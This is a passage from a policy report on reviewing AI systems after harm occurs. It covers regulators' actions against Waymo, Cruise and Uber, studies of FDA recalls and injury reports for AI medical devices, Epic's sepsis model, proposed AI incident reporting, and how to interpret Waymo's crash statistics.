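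Repeated incidents and failed fixes seem to have mattered most in Waymo's case. The DMV let the company deal with the May incidents and stepped in when Waymo's cars made the same mistake after an update. When a fault returns after a fix, officials learn that the company doesn't fully understand it, which is a good reason to stop accepting the company's assurances.

But a failed correction doesn't always lead to a stop. Waymo's cars had also been passing stopped school buses, and the company updated the software on 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA asked Waymo for more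 details. In November 2026 the agency was still investigating whether the fix had worked, even though most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place.

The different responses are probably due more to the authorities' powers than to the danger. The DMV can change a permit quickly if it finds an imminent hazard, and the company then has to make the case for its return, whereas NHTSA has to prove a defect before it can order a recall. With Waymo, the DMV could also use milder powers that it had lacked when it negotiated with Cruise in August 2023. It may therefore have responded more quickly because it had better options rather than because it tolerated less risk.

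Lack of candour had its clearest effect in Cruise's case. The DMV left the company's permits in place during the ten days when it had seen only part of the video, and suspended them 11 days after receiving all of it. The full video showed officials both that the car was more dangerous than they had thought and that Cruise had left them with a false impression, so nobody can tell which discovery influenced the suspension more. Cruise later paid two federal penalties for its lack of candour, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

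Officials are right to treat candour as a safety issue, because most of what they know about a driverless car comes from its maker. If a company conceals one crash, officials have to doubt its test results and mileage as well. But a company that expects to lose its permit for reporting an embarrassing event has more reason to hide it. The authority can reduce that temptation by imposing a narrow restriction when a company honestly reports a warning sign, and suspending permits only for serious danger or concealment.

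Publicity may also have influenced these decisions. Police released video of the Uber crash, and Ducey referred to it when suspending the tests. A clip of a Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol spread widely online before the DMV's order became public. Officials might have acted without either video, but a filmed incident is harder to ignore than one recorded only in a database. The DMV didn't disclose its order for six days, which suggests that it wasn't acting mainly for publicity.

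### Fleets that nobody stopped

These four cases can't show how well authorities choose which fleets to stop, because they leave out every fleet that kept driving. At the peak, 58 companies held California permits to test with a safety driver. Some of the other fleets may have been safe, some may have had dangerous faults that nobody noticed, and some may have had faults that officials knew about and tolerated. In the school-bus incidents, for example, a known problem led to an investigation instead of a ban.

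Reports on stopped fleets can make the authorities look alert without showing how many dangerous fleets they missed. Stopping four fleets with faults as serious as Waymo's would be a good record if only five fleets had such faults, but it would mean missing 80% of them if 20 did. Estimating the share that officials stop would require a record of incidents at every company, including those that led to no action.

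The cases are also a poor guide to how often machine learning fails. Pony.ai's fault was a rounding error in a diagnostic check. Uber's system misclassified Herzberg, but engineers had also designed it to discard her earlier positions and delay braking, and had switched off Volvo's backup. Cruise's car carried out a response programmed for a different kind of collision. It is unclear from Waymo's recall report how much of its fault came from a trained network. An authority that examined only the learned parts of these systems would have missed several of the decisions that made them dangerous.

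The reports also don't show how many injuries the stops prevented. Waymo's cars might have kept entering closed lanes for a year without hitting anyone, or they might have killed a worker the following week. Passengers still had to travel. Some probably took longer trips on surface streets, and others may have ridden with human drivers, who also crash. In this respect, a freeway ban is easier to justify than a total ban, because it stops the driving in which the fault appeared and keeps most of the service.

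The DMV could make later comparisons fairer by publishing a short account of each serious incident it reviews, including those where it let the cars keep operating.

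## Recall, incident and crash records: what they catch and miss

Official records cover many more systems than case reports do. The FDA keeps databases of device recalls and injury reports, and NHTSA collects crash reports from companies that run automated cars. Researchers have used the FDA's records to examine whether evidence gathered before sale predicts failure afterwards. If it does, regulators have a good reason to ask for more such evidence.

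### Whether clinical testing predicts recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, for a total of 182. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these, and delays or loss of function for 44.

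Recalls of AI devices are more common soon after clearance than later. Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). That share could be inflated because many of the AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But the researchers found the same pattern when they allowed for each device's time on the market: an estimated 96.6% of devices remain free of recalls after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore have a first recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year after that.

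Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, for example, they would recall about 8% of those without it.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. They studied 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024.

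| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Ren and colleagues then calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly recalls accumulate in two groups. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the ratio was 1.39 for devices with missing information compared with those that had a reported study. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. They still treat this as an increased risk because their rule required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which is a low threshold for a finding that might change the law.

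### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' raw figures are similar. In the second study, 398 devices had no clinical study or had missing information. Companies recalled 30 of them (7.5%), and their odds of recall were about 3.1 times those of devices with a clinical study. The gap between 2.8 and 1.39 therefore comes mostly from the analysis.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 characteristics, including whether the product combined software with hardware. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that did and 2.1% of standalone software. If makers of hardware report clinical studies less often, hardware could explain part of the difference that Lee and colleagues attribute to missing validation.

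Other adjustments may hide a real effect. The model used by Ren and colleagues adjusts for problems reported after a device went on sale. Suppose a company skips clinical testing, its software misreads scans from some hospitals, the hospitals complain and the company recalls the product. A model that compares only devices with similar complaints will attribute the recall to the complaints rather than the missing test. This adjustment helps show which complaints precede recalls, but it makes 1.39 a poor estimate of what clinical testing could prevent.

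The statistical method also shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero, because it assumes that most characteristics have little effect. With 43 recalls and over 30 characteristics, this is a sensible protection against chance patterns, but it can shrink real effects too.

Lee and colleagues relied on public FDA summaries, so they couldn't distinguish companies that ran no test from those that ran one but didn't publish it. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" their numbers, but didn't identify an error. A later recall-prediction tool, *PROACTIVE-AI*, ranked the number of patients in clinical trials as the strongest predictor of recall. This adds little confirmation because the tool used the dataset that Lee and colleagues had compiled, though its developers present the result as support from an independent method.

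Untested devices are probably recalled more often than tested ones, at somewhere between one and three times the rate. Neither study shows that compulsory testing would reduce recalls by that much, because companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

### What a recall can mean

A recall can be a sign of good monitoring. Suppose two companies sell software that detects collapsed lungs, and both products have the same weakness on images from portable X-ray machines. One company compares its software's results with final diagnoses every month, finds the weakness and issues a recall. The other never checks. The FDA's database then contains a recall for the company that monitored its software and none for its competitor.

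This could partly explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53.2% of the AI devices, accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. After adjustment, their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too early. Large companies also tend to have more customers who can notice a fault and more staff who know the reporting rules. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

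Some corrections never enter the database because companies don't label them as recalls, so Lee and colleagues could not count them. A regulator who ranked makers by number of recalls would therefore reward those that fix faults quietly or don't look for them. The time a company takes to finish a correction is a better guide. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recall events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

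### Injury reports that can't identify the AI

*Adverse-event reports*, a level below recalls, describe harm or a malfunction involving a product. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA stores these reports, along with any submitted by patients and health workers, in a public database called MAUDE.

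A report on an AI device often contains too little information to show whether the AI contributed to the problem. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports. They judged 108 (25.2%) to be potentially related to AI and had too little information to classify another 148 (34.5%). Even if the AI contributed in all 108, the share of reports in which it contributed could be anywhere from 25% to 60%.

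The share of incidents attributed to the algorithm depends partly on how researchers classify causes. In a study of 266 events, described in Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithm. But a blurred scan that leads to a wrong diagnosis could belong in either group, since better software might have rejected the scan.

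In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies bacteria and a blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. They attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in their own table the four most-reported product types account for only 82%. Either way, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

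Reports were also incomplete. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with about 22% for medical devices in general. Two reports were listed as deaths, but the people who filed them did not think the device was responsible. In another case, a patient whose heart scan wrongly came back clear later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

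The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. Babic and colleagues point out that a product may have many reports because its maker is diligent, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how often people use the product. A remote heart-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Comparing a product's reports before and after a change has the same weakness. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had eight unconfirmed reports in about three years before its maker added machine learning. To judge whether the AI made the system more dangerous, an investigator would need to know how many operations used each version and what went wrong in them.

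Some faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Suppose software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the software gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but somebody has to look at all 100 to find out. People also fail to report problems that they could see. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* attributes this partly to staff who don't connect the harm with the device or don't know how to report it. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting it.

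### A weak model that no accident exposed

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 2,552 of these stays involved sepsis and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. By these figures, only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

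No single patient's case could have revealed this weakness. When the model gives no alert and a patient dies of sepsis, the death looks like any other sepsis death, and doctors who suspected sepsis themselves have no reason to notice the missing alert. The researchers found the weakness by comparing thousands of scores with the patients' outcomes.

Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis. Epic used billing codes, whereas the researchers used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model can score well partly by flagging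 patients whom doctors have already identified.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They measured the chance that each version gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Depending on the health system, this chance was 65% to 84% for the first version and 82% to 92% for the second. Guessing would give 50%.

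The new version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch one case due within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

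Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at nine hospitals, recording its scores without showing them to staff. Across 198,494 visits, there were 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. The model's score on the measure above ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions, so a hospital could meet or miss a target depending on which definition it chose. A silent trial is a good way to find this out because nobody depends on the model's alerts during it.

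Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The first version's accuracy varied widely, so some organisations may have found it adequate. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the second version saves lives.

### Reporting across all of AI

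*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adverse-event reporting for AI in general, particularly the most advanced general-purpose models. A government would have to decide which events to include, what a report must contain, who must report and how soon, who may see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

One proposal recommends compulsory reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and voluntary reports for less serious ones. A broad or vague duty could flood officials with poor reports and discourage companies from cooperating. The proposal would help officials learn what companies already know, and it needs less money at the start than licensing or audits, which matters because the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. A July 2025 White House plan called for more capacity to respond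 to AI incidents but not for a full reporting system.

Starting with severe events is sensible, but it lets companies choose whether to report precursors, such as the imagined taxi's near miss. Legal protection for companies that report honestly would help.

Incident reports would also miss a model like the one for sepsis, because nobody sees an incident. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers of medical devices report every three months on how each device performs for different groups of patients, and on significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. This would cost companies more than reporting the occasional injury, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing harm. For software that guides urgent treatment, the extra cost is probably worth it.

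### Waymo's crash figures

Road crashes are easier to notice than missed diagnoses, but a crash count means little without the distance driven. The California State Assembly counted 927 crashes that automated-vehicle companies reported to NHTSA in the year to June 2026. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

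By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had. The number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction together imply how many crashes there were:

| Crash type | Fewer crashes, by Waymo's account | Human drivers, implied | Waymo, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
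| Any injury | 841 (82%) | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Any airbag deployed | 357 (82%) | About 435 | About 78 |
| Serious injury or death | 55 (95%) | About 58 | About 3 |

The figure for all injuries is based on enough crashes to be fairly precise. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes. There could easily have been one or eight by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, and 270 million miles is too few to compare deaths usefully.

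Waymo multiplies the distance its cars drove in each area by the average crash rate of human drivers there, then compares the result with its cars' own crashes, regardless of fault. An earlier version of Waymo's data page said the human rates were for surface streets, so the comparison was a poor guide to driving on freeways. The benchmark is also an average driver, a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British law, though a reduction of 82% is large enough that Waymo's cars might meet that standard too.

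Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. These results make it less likely that the cars protect passengers by putting everyone else at greater risk. But road workers are a tiny share of pedestrians, so a fault that endangers them could leave the 92% figure almost unchanged.

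The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. Automated-car companies report even slight bumps, whereas records of human crashes mostly cover those that the police recorded. IIHS therefore estimated which of 736 automated-driving crashes the police would normally have recorded. Only 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, 2026). IIHS counted a broader class of crashes than Waymo's injury figure does, so the two percentages needn't match. Its result is the best evidence that the low crash rate isn't a product of Waymo's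 own method.

### A product that keeps changing

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the miles were driven by a different product from the one now on the road (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). He also says in the article that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that fleets should be far safer than human drivers before they expand.

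Reimer's objection matters less for common crashes than for rare ones. Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At the rates in the table, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 34. If an update doubled Waymo's rate, its cars would have about 68 in a quarter, which would almost never happen by chance at the old rate.

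However, this would be hard to see in the published total, because adding one quarter at double the usual rate to the earlier 220 million miles would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to about 79%. The company could largely answer the objection by publishing results for each quarter and each major software version. This wouldn't work for serious injuries, because a normal quarter would have fewer than one.

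### A good average with a dangerous fault

Crash records can expose a fault that keeps causing the same kind of crash. In 2023 NHTSA investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and other vehicles hit them from behind. Cruise recalled and corrected the software, and the agency closed the investigation in August 2024. When a power cut disabled traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the road, but crash totals don't include stopped cars that nobody hits.

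A fault may also be too rare to affect the average and still be worth stopping. Waymo's 82% is an average across its whole fleet, whereas California's regulator restricted freeway driving in November 2026 out of concern about cars that drove into roadworks, so the restriction doesn't contradict the company's figure.

In this invented example, a fleet drives 5 million freeway miles each quarter, 5% of them on routes with roadworks. Human drivers would injure someone once per million miles. The automated cars do so once per 5 million miles, but they also hit two road workers in closed lanes. Half of the workers who are hit die, compared with one in a hundred people injured in other crashes. For simplicity, each injury crash hurts one person, and a human drives any trip the fleet gives up.

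| Decision | Injury crashes per quarter | Deaths per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Let the fleet use every freeway | 3 | About 1 |
| Ban it from freeways | 5 | 0.05 |
| Ban it only from routes with roadworks | 1.2 | About 0.01 |

Even with the fault, the fleet injures fewer people on freeways than human drivers would. A regulator who looked only at injuries would therefore let it keep using them, but banning it from all freeways prevents nearly all the deaths. A ban limited to freeway roadworks is better for both injuries and deaths, because it avoids the fault and keeps most of the benefit. If the company can't keep an accurate list of roadworks, the full freeway ban is the safest choice until it fixes the fault.

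Whether to impose a restriction should depend mainly on how much harm the fault does, how much benefit the restriction gives up and how soon the company can correct the fault. A good average safety record across the fleet is a strong reason to keep the restriction narrow, but it has little bearing on whether to impose one.

### When review after the fact works

Accident-triggered review works best when people can see the harm, trace it to the system, count enough cases to find a pattern, and undo or repair the damage. These conditions vary a great deal between uses:

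| Harm | Visible? | Attributable? | Frequent enough to count? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars run into the back of a driverless car that brakes hard | Yes | Usually, from the car's data | Yes, in a large fleet | Mostly, if the crashes are minor |
| An acne cream chosen by software irritates the skin | Yes | Usually | Yes, once many patients use it | Yes |
| A hospital model fails to flag sepsis | No | Rarely | Only if someone compares scores with outcomes | Not if the patient dies |
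| A driverless car kills a road worker | Yes | Usually, from the car's data | No | No |

Regulators can supply some of the missing conditions by requiring data logs, so that investigators can trace a failure, and regular comparisons of predictions with outcomes, to reveal hidden errors. If deaths are too rare for a count to be informative, regulators can count precursors, such as entries into the wrong lane. One well-recorded crash can also show how a system fails, as Uber's crash in Tempe did. Counting matters most for faults that make harm slightly more likely without making any single case look unusual.

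Records can't undo a death, so when the first failure could kill, officials need to examine the system before use or limit its use so tightly that a failure is unlikely to harm anyone. They can reasonably allow a system earlier and learn from the reports when the worst likely result is a rash or a dented bumper.
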